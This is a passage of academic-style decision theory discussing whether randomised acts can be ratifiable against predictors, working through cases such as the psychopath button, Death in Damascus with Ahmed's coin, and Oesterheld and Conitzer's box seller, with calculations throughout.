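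The restriction to two acts matters, however. Suppose there are three boxes in a circle. The predictor puts $10 in the box it expects you to open, $11 in the next box round, and nothing in the third. No pure act is ratifiable, since whichever box you choose, you can foresee wishing you had opened the next one for an extra dollar. But if you choose with a fair three-sided die and an act predictor foresees the roll, you are certain to get $10. Opening any particular box regardless of the roll is worth (10 + 11 + 0) ÷ 3 = $7. The correlation between the roll and the state raises your payoff here, so the plain average of $7 is too low and the randomised act beats every pure act. Whether some other odds would beat it depends on how the roll would have come out under those odds. This example is not Plommer's and does not conflict with his proof, but it shows that his conclusion cannot extend to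 every unstable problem with an act predictor.

### The psychopath button

The psychopath button has no predictor, but the same calculation applies if a person's act is evidence about his mental health. In Plommer's version, Paul is 95% confident that he is a psychopath if he presses and 5% confident if he does not. The payoffs are the same as in Arntzenius's version.

The two pure acts are equally good when Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11. This requires a probability of 1/22 that he presses, since 1/22 × 0.95 + 21/22 × 0.05 = 1/11. Both pure acts are then worth 0, and by the plain average so is the randomised act. His actual prospects look like this:

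| Outcome | Probability | Utility | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not press | 21/22 ≈ 0.9545 | 0 | 0 |
| Presses and is a psychopath | 19/440 ≈ 0.0432 | −100 | −4.318 |
| Presses and is not a psychopath | 1/440 ≈ 0.0023 | 10 | 0.023 |

The total is −189/44, or about −4.3. It is negative because pressing breaks even only if he is ten times as likely not to be a psychopath as to be one, and if he does press, he is nineteen times as likely to be one as not.

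Plommer leaves the proof for other odds as an exercise. If Paul presses with probability q, the randomised act is worth −94.5q. Not pressing is worth 0, which is better for any q above 0. Pressing outright is worth 4.5 − 99q, which is better for any q below 1. So no odds are ratifiable. Arntzenius's own figures give an even worse result. If Johnny really pressed with probability about 0.1, and pressing after a draw were as bad a sign as pressing deliberately, the randomised act would be worth 0.1 × (−89), or about −9.

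An obvious objection is that the odds Paul chooses may be evidence about his mental health, but the roll of a die cannot be. The draw would then be independent of the state, and the plain average would be correct. Plommer replies that this contradicts the description of the case. If the draw were independent of Paul's mental health, his credence that he is a psychopath would be the same whether or not he ended up pressing, but the case specifies 95% if he does and 5% if he doesn't.

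This is right, but someone could answer that the two percentages describe people who press deliberately, not people who press because of a die. Plommer's second reply deals with this objection better. He says he is discussing the version in which the percentages apply however Paul comes to press, and he points out that Wallace describes the case the same way. A reader who imagines a die unconnected with Paul's mental health is therefore imagining a different case, in which she may average.

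### When the draw is independent but randomising still fails

Even an independent draw does not guarantee a ratifiable act. Joyce (2009) explains this in his lecture slides, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, using a numerical version of the shooting case. In this version, 30% of the population have the lesion. Of these, 70% have the nerve to shoot, but they always miss. Only 10% of the others shoot, and they never miss. As before, hitting is worth 10, missing −10 and refraining 0. Shooting is therefore initially worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4.

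Now suppose the person uses a device that makes her shoot with probability q, and that neither her choice to use it nor its result is evidence about the lesion. The plain average is then correct, and the randomised act is worth 4q. Her credence that she has the lesion has not changed, so shooting outright is still worth 4, and she prefers it. Randomising worked against an odds predictor because choosing the odds was evidence about the boxes, and at 11/20 this evidence made them equally good. Here there is no such evidence, so the randomised act ties with the pure acts only if her credence that she has the lesion is exactly 1/2.

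If shooting on the device's instruction is just as strong a sign of the lesion as shooting deliberately, the randomised act has a different value on Joyce's figures. The credence in the lesion is 0.75 for someone who shoots and 0.125 for someone who refrains. Shooting and refraining are both worth 0 when the probability of shooting is 0.6. The randomised act with that probability is worth 0.6 × (10 − 20 × 0.75) = −3. Joyce concludes that a person whose deliberation has reached a balance point may choose either pure act or any randomised act. For the randomised acts, this holds only if the draw is independent of the lesion. Plommer makes essentially this complaint about a later article in which Joyce repeats the claim.

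Joyce also mentions that people can go back on a draw. Someone might toss a coin to decide whether to shoot, get the result for shooting, and find that she can't do it. Suppose the coin is fair, people with the lesion always follow the result, and people without the lesion lose their nerve nine times out of ten when the result is to shoot. The coin is independent of the lesion, but the act is not, since about 81% of those who shoot will have the lesion. The arrangement is worth 0.15 × (−10) + 0.035 × 10 = −1.15, whereas a plain average at even odds would give 2. So the whole process that ends in the act has to be independent of the lesion, including what happens after the coin lands.

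### A draw that the predictor sometimes foresees

Plommer's two kinds of predictor are extremes, and he calculates nothing in between, so the following figures are an addition to his argument. Suppose the predictor foresees the result of your draw with probability r. Otherwise it foresees only your odds and fills the boxes by an independent draw of its own, as the host did. Suppose also that its chance of foreseeing the result doesn't depend on what the result is.

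At odds of 11/20, your credence that the money is in A is 9/20 in either case, so each box is still worth 55. The randomised act is worth

r × 5.5 + (1 − r) × 55 = 55 − 49.5r.

The randomised act is worth 49.5r dollars less than either pure act, where r is the probability that the predictor foresees the draw. Randomising therefore costs you about 50 cents on average if r is 1%, $4.95 if it is 10%, and $24.75 if it is 50%.

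The randomised act can be ratifiable only if r is exactly zero. Changing the odds does not help, because at any odds q the plain average overstates the act's worth by 200 × r × q × (1 − q). The average of the pure acts' worths cannot exceed the larger of the two, so if r is above zero, the randomised act is worth less than at least one of them. The condition that r be zero is hard to meet for anyone facing a predictor that has been right about everyone else. Still, the size of the shortfall seems relevant, and a yes-or-no test of ratifiability ignores it. When r is 1%, you have 50 cents' worth of reason to abandon the randomised act, whereas someone who has settled on opening A has $90 worth of reason to switch to B.

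### Should the draw's objective chances decide?

A causal decision theorist may dispute the figure of 5.5. She calculates by holding fixed what she can't influence, and she can't influence where the money is. If it is in A, a draw with odds of 11/20 gives her an 11/20 chance of $110 and a 9/20 chance of nothing, which is worth 60.5. If it is in B, the draw gives her an 11/20 chance of $10 and a 9/20 chance of $100, which is worth 50.5. Weighting these values by her credences gives 9/20 × 60.5 + 11/20 × 50.5 = 55. She may add that the match between the prediction and the draw is mere evidence, and that she took both boxes in Newcomb's problem because she ignores mere evidence.

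This reply is worth taking seriously because it uses the causal formula in a natural way. It depends on the principle that an act's worth is fixed by the objective chances of its outcomes, meaning the chances the physical set-up gives them, whatever anyone believes. Gallow gives a good test of this principle in *Decision and foreknowledge*, and reads the philosopher David Lewis's version of CDT as relying on it. A fair coin is about to land. For $50 you can buy a bet that pays out $150 if it lands heads. An oracle who can perceive the future, and whom you trust, tells you that it will land tails. If you go by the 50% chance of heads, the bet is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25, so you should take it despite what the oracle said. Gallow calls this terrible advice, which seems right.

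Philosophers have proposed different ways to avoid this advice. Gallow reports that Jack Spencer and others think the chance of heads is no longer 50% if the oracle knows the coin will land tails. Gallow keeps the chance at 50% but denies that the worth of the bet depends on it. He appeals to Sidney Morgenbesser's observation that if you turn down a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, it seems plainly true that you would have won if you had accepted, not just that you would have had a 50% chance of winning. Since the bet has no influence on the coin, we hold the result fixed when we imagine having accepted.

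Both ways of correcting the advice again give 5.5 in the two-box game. On Spencer's view, the act predictor's knowledge changes the chances. Given that the money is in A, the chance that the draw selects A is zero, so the causal theorist's own calculation gives 0 if the money is in A and 10 if it is in B. Now suppose that the draw is a die that has already come to rest under a cup. Its result does not depend on whether you agree to follow it, so on Gallow's view you should hold both the result and the location of the money fixed. Only two combinations of result and location are possible, and following the die is worth 11/20 × 10 = 5.5.

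But if nobody rolls the die unless you decide to randomise, you cannot hold the result fixed in the same way when you imagine deciding otherwise. A weaker principle, which Gallow calls Strong Centering, is enough here. On this principle, if you actually do an act, then what would happen if you did it is what does happen. When you test whether a randomised act is ratifiable, you start out certain that you will do it. In every possibility you take seriously, you randomise and miss the $100, so by Strong Centering you would miss it if you randomised. Plommer's argument rests on the same principle, and he also derives the result from Lewis's formula by using credences about the draw within each state rather than chances.

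In the oracle's bet, Gallow finds that Strong Centering alone is not enough. If c is your credence that you will bet, it makes betting worth 25 − 75c. The bet therefore looks attractive when c is below 1/3 and unattractive when c is above it, even though you know all along that it will lose. To avoid this, Gallow also requires that whatever does not causally depend on your choice stays fixed. But for someone who is sure she will bet, c is 1 and Strong Centering alone gives the correct value, −50. It goes wrong only for people who are undecided, which does not affect the test of ratifiability, because that test is about people who have made up their minds.

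The comparison with Newcomb's problem also fails. A two-boxer ignores the correlation between the money and her decision because she can choose the decision but not the money. In the randomised case, the relevant correlation is between the money and the result of the draw, and she can choose neither. She therefore has no more reason to ignore it than to ignore the correlation between Tom's species and Tim's.

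If the act predictor works by ordinary means, it is doubtful that the draw ever had the objective chances that the reply assumes. If the predictor read the result from an earlier brain scan, the facts in the scan had already settled the result, and the 11/20 reflected only your ignorance of them. To keep the figure of 55, a causal theorist has to say that the predictor's foresight doesn't change the chances, and that the worth of an act depends on those chances even with that foresight. A theorist who accepts both claims must also recommend betting on heads after the oracle has spoken.

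### Penalties for randomising

A predictor can also discourage randising without predicting the outcome of the draw. In a note to his 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to randomise. Joyce likewise lists penalties for randomising among the reasons not to rely on it.

The effect of a penalty for randomising depends on when it applies. Suppose that the host in the two-box game is an odds predictor and charges you a cent when you toss the coin. At odds of 11/20, every act is worth $55 before the charge, so the cent makes the randomised act slightly worse than either pure act, and it is no longer ratifiable. Suppose instead that the host charges nothing but puts in only $60, rather than $100, when he foresees that you will randomise. If he places the $60 in A with probability 5/12, each box is worth $35, and so is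 the randomised act. That is $20 less than in the original game, but you have no reason to change your mind, because the host has put in only $60 whether or not you toss the coin.

Nozick's penalty is of this second kind, since the predictor has already imposed it by the time you choose. It makes no difference to the causal argument for taking both boxes, but it matters to a follower of EDT because it prevents you from gaining by randomising. Suppose instead that there were no penalty, and the predictor foresaw your odds and put in the million whenever your chance of taking one box was at least 1/2. You could then toss a fair coin, be sure of the million, and collect the extra $1,000 half the time, for an average of $1,000,500.

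### Neal on whether randomising is allowed

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) says the rule seems arbitrary, and compares it to a rule that the predictor will withhold the million if you use logarithms while thinking about the problem. He argues that randomising is a common strategy in games and that it is odd to forbid it here.

But Neal also points out that allowing randomised acts changes the problem. He takes Newcomb's problem to require that, given the act you end up doing, nothing you know about yourself should alter your confidence in the prediction. If the predictor is 80% accurate, you should be 80% confident that it was right, whether you take one box or both. Suppose that half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor can tell the two groups apart but cannot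 foresee their draws. It predicts one box for everyone in the first group and two boxes for everyone in the second, and is right 80% of the time. If you are in the first group, you can work out that it predicted one box for you. You should then be certain that it was right if the draw makes you take one box and wrong if the draw makes you take both.

This is an odds predictor. A record of accuracy is not enough to identify one, because an act predictor that made random mistakes could have the same 80% record. Neal therefore considers a weaker condition, which requires only that you be 80% confident that the prediction is right before you know the result of your draw. He also mentions a variant from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which a predictor that expects you to take one box with probability p puts in the million with probability p. EDT then recommends setting p to 1 and CDT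 recommends 0, so the original disagreement remains.

Neal thinks that participants in the standard problem usually have no reason to randomise and that randomisation can be left out of most discussions. This seems right for Newcomb's problem, where both EDT and CDT favour a pure act, but it does not apply to the two-box game.

Neal also describes draws that only look random. You might decide to take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You are unlikely to know the sum before you work it out, so the choice seems random to you. A predictor that could simulate your thoughts in detail might work it out first. If it also simulated the room, it might foresee how a coin would land. Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human being so precisely. He notes that it would be easy with an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer and cut off from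 outside input, because the predictor could copy the program and run it on a faster machine. The predictor could then foresee the program's internal "random" choices too. He regards this as a different problem from the standard one, which is about human choosers.

In one of Neal's scenarios, randomising does pay. The predictor runs three imperfect simulations of you and puts the million in the opaque box if at least two of them take one box. You cannot tell whether you are the real participant or one of the simulations, and you want the real participant to do well. Neal assumes that all four of you use the same odds but draw separately. If each takes one box with probability p, the chance that at least two of the three simulations do so is 3p² − 2p³. The real participant's average payoff is then

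1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + 1,000 × (1 − p).

The expected payoff is highest when p, the probability of taking only one box, is about 0.99983, and it then exceeds $1,000,000 by about eight cents. A small chance of taking both boxes barely reduces the chance of getting the million, because two simulations would have to take both boxes for the million to be lost. Given Neal's assumptions, these odds are stable under both EDT and CDT.

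The eight cents depend on the draws being separate. If the simulations reproduced the real participant's draw as well as the odds, then whenever she drew the option of taking both boxes, all three simulations would take both boxes too, and the opaque box would be empty. With the same odds, she would then get about $167 less on average than if she simply took one box.

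## Paying for a coin the predictor cannot foresee

So far the coins have mostly been free. Suppose that a woman has met Death in Damascus and that he is an act predictor for anything she might do on her own, even if she leaves the choice to a random-seeming process in her head. A merchant offers her a coin whose result Death cannot foresee. She values survival at 1,000 and death at 0, travel is free, and the coin costs 1. If she buys it, she will go to Aleppo on heads and stay in Damascus on tails. Death then has an even chance of missing her, whichever city is in his book. Buying the coin therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499, compared with 0 for not buying it, since she would then be certain to die.

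A follower of CDT refuses the coin. Her deliberation settles when she thinks she is equally likely to stay or leave, and so thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Each city is then worth 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 to her, which is more than the coin's 499.

### Two probabilities of survival

At this balance point, she has credence 1/2 that she will stay and Death will be in Damascus, and credence 1/2 that she will leave and Death will be in Aleppo. She gives no credence to their missing each other, so she thinks she has no chance of surviving.

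The causal calculation for staying uses her credence that Death is in Aleppo, which is 1/2. But all of that credence comes from the possibility in which she goes to Aleppo herself. The calculation keeps Death there, puts her back in Damascus, and counts her as saved. To work out what will happen if she stays, she would use her credence that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, which is 0. The two probabilities differ because her staying is evidence about what Death has written. With the coin they agree, since its result is no evidence about his location:

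| | Survival probability in the causal calculation | Survival probability given that she does it | Causal worth | Average she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 1/2 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Go to Aleppo | 1/2 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Buy the coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 499 | 499 |

She would refuse the coin with any other credences too. If p is her credence that Death is in Damascus, staying is worth 1,000(1 − p) and leaving is worth 1,000p. These values add up to 1,000, so at least one option is always worth 500 or more. Even if she is sure that she will buy the coin, she would rather pick a city and save the fee. Buying the coin is therefore not ratifiable at any price above zero.

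### Ahmed's merchant and Carl

The philosopher Arif Ahmed introduced the merchant in a 2014 article, *Dicing with Death*, as a counterexample to CDT. His figures appear in an undergraduate dissertation that defends CDT against him, by Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*. Survival is worth 10 and the merchant charges a small fee, Δ:

| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
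|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the coin | −Δ | 10 − Δ | 10 − Δ | −Δ |

The coin gives an even chance of avoiding Death wherever he is, so following it is worth 5 − Δ. This beats staying only if the probability that Death is in Aleppo is below (5 − Δ)/10, but then going to Aleppo is worth more than 5 + Δ. The coin is therefore never the best option on CDT. Ahmed thinks the coin is obviously the rational choice and concludes that CDT is false. Lu accepts the mathematics but disputes that only the coin is rational.

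In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe Carl, who follows CDT. Carl values survival at $1,000,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and a truly random coin costs $1. Because fleeing costs money, his balance point is a 50.05% chance of staying and a 49.95% chance of fleeing. He can follow these odds with a pseudo-random process that Death can predict but he cannot. Yudkowsky and Soares say he values this at $500,500, the same as what he expects from the truly random coin, so he won't pay $1 for it.

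If fleeing costs $1,000, as they stipulate, both figures should be $499,500. At the balance point, the value of staying, 0.4995 × 1,000,000, equals the value of fleeing, 0.5005 × 1,000,000 − 1,000. Their figure is right if Carl counts the $1,000 he saves by staying as a gain. With the corrected figures, the two options are still tied and Carl still refuses the coin. He saves a dollar and dies, although the coin would have been worth $499,499 to him on average.

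Carl might also give up before he reaches the balance point, and act on whatever he then believes. If q is his credence that Death is in Damascus, he acts as if his chance of survival were the larger of q and 1 − q. That is at least 1/2, so he still refuses to buy the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational". They propose functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure had a different output, and assumes that accurate predictions of the procedure would change to match. An agent who reasons this way expects to die whichever city she chooses, so she has good reason to buy the coin. But a follower of EDT would buy it too, so the example counts against holding Death's location fixed but gives no reason to prefer functional decision theory to EDT.

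### Replies from causal decision theorists

One reply is that the chooser hasn't finished deliberating. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) answers Egan's examples by insisting that people consider all the available information about what their acts would cause before they choose. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) applies this advice to a case where survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. Someone who starts 90% confident that she will stay values fleeing at $899 and staying at $100. Further deliberation brings her credence that she will stay to 0.5005, at which point both options are worth $499.50. A fair coin that Death cannot foresee is also worth $499.50 before its price. Joyce's advice therefore prevents a hasty choice, but she still won't pay for the coin.

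Lu asks why anyone would pay to randomise when she can do it for nothing. She might turn herself into a chance device, as Harper suggested, or toss the penny she would have given the merchant. Schwarz, in a reply to Ahmed also called *Dicing with death*, explains when this works. If deliberation ends in perfect indecision, something other than deliberation has to break the tie, and Death may or may not foresee the result. With survival worth 10 and a fee of d, the average payoffs are as follows, if followers of CDT do end up undecided:

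| What Death can foresee | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In Ahmed's story, Death foresees the tie-break but not the coin, so the free tie-break is worthless. Refusing to pay for the coin would be sensible if Death could not foresee the tie-break either.

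Lu doubts that this case makes sense. If Death predicts people by fitting statistical models to their past behaviour, he has no relevant data, since nobody has a history of such meetings. If he simulates their thinking, Lu argues, he can get only as far as the balance point, because what happens next seems random even to the person deliberating. The argument about data has some force if Death relies on statistics. The argument about simulation is weaker, because Death could have a complete scan of the merchant's brain and still know nothing about a coin in her pocket.

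Schwarz has a better reply: CDT does not recommend indecision in this case either. If Death foresees the tie-break, an undecided person is certain to die, so her indecision is worth 0, not the average of the two cities. With the figures used at the start, either city looks better to her than staying undecided by 500, and the coin does by 499. If she settles on the coin, either city looks better than the coin by 1. No option is stable, so CDT does not tell her to refuse the coin and stay undecided. Schwarz admits that this is "a little awkward", but adds that deciding to use the coin has the highest worth of these unstable states when each is judged by the beliefs she has in that state. That may be a reason to choose the coin, but it is an additional rule and not part of CDT.

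A fee can remove every stable option in ordinary games too. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proves that a ratifiable act always exists if randomising is free, the draw keeps its odds in every state of the world, and the evidence a randomised act provides is the corresponding mixture of the evidence the pure acts provide. He then considers rock-paper-scissors with a small charge for randomising. A player who randomises could avoid the charge by playing a single move that is a best reply to her opponent's odds, so she has a reason to stop. If neither player randomises, at least one would want to change her move. The game therefore has no equilibrium, however small the charge.

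Harper called cases with no ratifiable act "genuinely pathological" and was content for CDT to recommend nothing in them. Halpern disagrees, arguing that randomising takes mental effort, so it is quite normal for it to carry a penalty. This seems right, and it makes the instability less unusual, but it doesn't make refusing the coin any more attractive.

To weaken the intuition that one should buy the coin, Schwarz supposes that you must give up your arms to get it. A follower of EDT may still buy it if she would rather live without arms than die. But once you are fairly sure that you will toss the coin, Death's location no longer depends on a correct forecast of where you will go, so walking straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same chance of survival with your arms intact. The causal view is most appealing in this case, because most people would be tempted to skip the coin and walk. But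 if you give in to that temptation, Death will have foreseen that too.

Lu tries to explain away the intuition by comparing two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and you have a gadget that randomises the direction of your kick but leaves a small scar. In the first, the goalkeeper watches your movements as you kick, so the gadget spoils his information. In the second, he decides which way to dive when you step onto the pitch, then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks that you should use the gadget only when the goalkeeper is watching, and that people want Ahmed's coin because they confuse the two cases. The contrast illustrates well what matters in CDT, which is whether the gadget causes the forecast to fail. But if the goalkeeper with his eyes shut saves 99% of ordinary kicks and only half of the randomised ones, using the gadget still seems worth a small scar. Readers who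 share Lu's intuition probably doubt that he would maintain that record.

Finally, a causal decision theorist can accept that she will do badly and blame the situation. Lu says that anyone who meets Death has been dealt a bad hand. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, takes a similar view of Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers can say that the one-boxers were lucky to have a full box. This excuse is harder to make in Death in Damascus, because everyone there has equally good options. Each person would survive in one city and die in the other, and she can buy a coin to choose between them. Those who buy the coin survive half the time, while those who refuse it always die. Someone who refuses can say only that she picked the wrong city, as she expected to.

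### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

A predictor can also profit from this mistake, if it is one. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. You may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy, and you both believe that her predictions are 75% accurate. A box you buy contains the $3 only if she was wrong, so you can expect to lose $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. A follower of EDT buys neither box and loses nothing.

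A follower of CDT buys a box. Let p₁ and p₂ be her credences that the seller predicted she would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ her credence that the seller predicted neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Once she has paid, she will agree with the seller that her box is probably empty.

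In a longer version, the seller makes a prediction on Sunday, sells the boxes on Tuesday, and on Monday offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. On Monday, a buyer who follows CDT treats her Tuesday purchase like any other future event and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so she pays. She is now certain to be $0.20 poorer, though she could have refused both offers and lost nothing. A follower of any other theory would also be advised to pay on Monday if she expected to follow CDT on Tuesday, so the problem comes from the Tuesday purchase.

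The seller needs to do only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict causal decision theorists well enough. If she is right 55% of the time and puts in $2.10 instead of $3, the buyer still thinks one of the boxes is worth buying, and the seller still makes about 5 cents per sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. They also point out that a seller with the source code of a deterministic computer program could predict it perfectly. Anyone who insists that CDT agents can't be predicted well enough would have to conclude that no such program could follow CDT, which would be odd.

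If the buyer can choose a box by tossing a free coin whose outcome the seller cannot predict, she finds the $3 at least half the time and gains at least $0.50 on average. But CDT does not require her to toss it. At the balance point she is indifferent between the boxes and the coin, and if she settles ties by alphabetical order, the seller can predict her again. If the coin costs $0.10, she values it at $0.40 at the balance point and each box at $0.50, so she buys a box. She then loses $0.25 on average, when using the coin would have gained her at least $0.40.

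The seller can also respond to the coin. In one variant, she leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. This may backfire, because a buyer who thinks the boxes are probably empty has a causal reason to keep her dollar. In another, the seller watches for the toss and takes the money out if she sees one. Tossing the coin then causes the boxes to be empty, so a follower of CDT doesn't toss it and faces the original offer again.

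Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. They consider the reply that such cases lie outside the theory's scope, but CDT became distinctive largely through its treatment of Newcomb's problem, which is just as artificial. They also consider a version of CDT in which agents follow whatever plan they would have committed to in advance. These agents avoid the 20-cent fee, but they still buy a box when there is only one decision to make.

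A more promising change is to let the buyer have several sets of credences at once, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 probably is. She rates each option by the set that gives it the lowest expected value. She then buys neither box, and she can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The same rule recommends the coin in Death in Damascus, because each city has a very low expected value on some of her credences, while the coin is worth 499 wherever Death is.

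Ordinary risk aversion would not be enough to justify paying for the coin. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends causal decision theorists who are averse to risk, and a sufficiently cautious buyer would decline the boxes. But with even credences about which city Death is in, going to either city offers an even chance of 1,000 or 0, while the coin offers an even chance of 999 or −1, so no attitude to risk makes the coin better.

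### Which coins are worth buying

Someone who faced such offers repeatedly could learn from the results. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) study agents that keep testing rules for choosing and follow those that earn the rewards predicted for them. In one example, an option pays 1/2 for certain, and another would pay 1 only if the agent did not choose it. The agent learns to take the certain 1/2, because the other option pays nothing whenever the agent tries it. They also prove that if one option always pays a random amount with a given average, the agent learns to earn at least that average. In a non-fatal version of the Damascus problem, the agent would learn to buy the coin.

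The coin can be worth buying even if Death usually foresees its result. Suppose Death foresees the result with probability r, whatever it is, and otherwise guesses. The agent then survives with probability (1 − r)/2, so the coin is worth 500(1 − r) − 1 after the fee. This is more than the 0 she can expect from picking a city as long as r is below 0.998. A coin that Death foresees 99% of the time, for example, is still worth 4.

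A coin whose outcome Death always foresees is worth −1, but it may look the same to her as the merchant's. Both land heads half the time, and she may be completely undecided before tossing either. She would learn more from what happened to the merchant's earlier customers. She should buy the coin if Death met about half of them, since his predictions then do not track how it lands, but not if he met them all.

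## Choosing and carrying out an act when no odds are stable

Suppose that an act predictor has filled the two boxes and no unforeseeable coins are available. Whatever odds you settle on, you would rather open one of the boxes outright, and if you settle on one box, you would rather open the other, but you still have to open a box. So far, however, we have only compared each randomised act with the two pure acts, and some other odds might do better than both pure acts.

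### What other odds would be worth

Suppose you have settled on opening A with probability p, and let q be another probability you could have chosen. Plommer asks what q would be worth to you, given that you are sure of p, and rejects two simple answers.

One answer values any alternative to your odds at the plain average of the two boxes. At p = 11/20, that average is $55, while keeping to your odds is worth $5.50, so changing them by a millionth would gain you $49.50. This assumes that so small a change could completely defeat a reliable predictor. The other answer values odds of q at $10q, which assumes that the forecast would have been right whichever odds you chose. But the forecast has already been made, so if changing your odds would change which box you open, it would also make the forecast wrong.

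To find an answer in between, Plommer assumes monotonicity: if odds of p would lead you to open A, then so would any higher odds of opening A. You can picture the draw as a hidden number between 0 and 1, with A as the result whenever the number is below your chosen odds. The predictor knows the number and your actual odds, p. If you had chosen a higher q instead, there would be three possibilities:

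| Hidden number | Probability | You would open | The $100 is in | You would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below p | p | A | B | $10 |
| Between p and q | q − p | A | A | $110 |
| Above q | 1 − q | B | A | $0 |

This is worth 10p + 110(q − p), or 10q + 100(q − p). If q is lower than p, then in the middle band you would open B and find the $100 there, which gives 10q + 100(p − q). The two cases combine into one formula:

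U(q | p) = 10q + 100|p − q|

You find the $100 only when the change of odds leads you to a different box, and the chance of that is |p − q|. For someone who has settled on 11/20, the alternatives look like this:

| Alternative odds of opening A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 55 | 32.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 11 | 27.5 | 55 |

Your own odds are the worst on the list. The worth rises steadily as the odds move away from yours in either direction, so the best alternative is always a pure act. Box A is best if p is below 11/20, box B is best if p is above it, and the two are equally good if p is exactly 11/20.

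The psychopath button works in a similar way, although Plommer needs a further assumption about which people would press at the new odds but not at the old ones. If the proportion of psychopaths among these people is the same as among everyone else who does not press, higher odds are worth 4.5q − 99p to Paul. Similarly, lower odds are worth −94.5q. Paul again does best at one end of the scale. Plommer does not claim that this is the correct way to divide the cases, since that depends on the causal details.

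Monotonicity matters because it excludes plans such as disobeying your own die. Suppose you have settled on following a die that selects A with probability 11/20, and you consider doing the opposite of whatever it selects. You would then open the box with the money every time, for an average of 0.55 × 100 + 0.45 × 110 = $104.50, far more than either pure act is worth. Monotonicity excludes this plan because it lowers the probability of opening A to 9/20 and yet has you open A in exactly the cases where you would otherwise have opened B. The plan isn't ratifiable either. If you settle on disobeying the die, an act predictor has foreseen that too, and the plan is worth only $4.50.

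### Regret after the draw

Once the die has landed, you will want to disobey it. Suppose it selects A. If you are going to follow it, you should now be sure that the money is in B, so A is worth $10 and B is worth $100. You are in the same position as someone who chose A without a die. Even if the randomised act had been ratifiable before the roll, it would now have become a pure act that is not ratifiable.

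Plommer considers this a serious objection to Arntzenius and Wallace, and doubts that either has an adequate answer. He sets it aside to pursue his argument about expected utility, and refers readers to the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, who developed this and related objections in a 2011 article. The objection has less force against an odds predictor. If the host made his own independent draw at 11/20, you learn nothing about the boxes from the result of your die. Both are still worth $55, so you have no reason to disobey the die, though no strong reason to obey it.

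With an act predictor, switching after the draw doesn't help you. If the die selects A and you switch to B, the predictor will have predicted B, and you get nothing. If it selects B and you switch to A, you get $10. After each switch you are tempted to switch again, because your new choice is evidence that the money is in the other box.

You could remove the temptation by binding yourself to the die's result, for example by connecting the die to a machine that opens the selected box. But you will still regret the result, and you now have to switch on the machine. As you reach for the switch, you should become confident that the machine will open the empty box, and you would then rather open either box yourself.

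### Joyce on permissible regret

It may be a mistake to look for an act you won't regret. Joyce (2012) argues that a rational person may knowingly choose an act she will regret, as long as she has first brought her beliefs to the balance point.

Joyce's main example is another version of the shooting case, in which the target is a despot named Alfred. The lesion affects 20% of the population. Of those who have it, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Only 10% of the others can, and they never miss. Hitting is worth 10, missing −30 and refraining 0, so at first shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Joyce compares someone who shoots at this point to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the face-down card she already holds. Her calculation is correct given her current beliefs, but she has ignored freely available evidence.

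Joyce therefore separates two principles. You should always evaluate acts by your current credences, but you should act on the evaluation only if those credences reflect all the freely available evidence about what your acts would cause. That evidence includes the fact that shooting now looks better, since this is a sign of the lesion. You have taken all of it into account only when your credence in the lesion is 1/4 and both acts are worth 0. At that point, Joyce says, either act is permissible in Murder Lesion.

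He grants that foreseen regret is usually a reason not to act. If an expert on hot peppers tells you that you will bitterly regret eating the one in your hand, you should put it down, because the warning lowers the value you expect from eating it. But at the balance point, you already know that you will regret either act, and the two still have equal expected utility.

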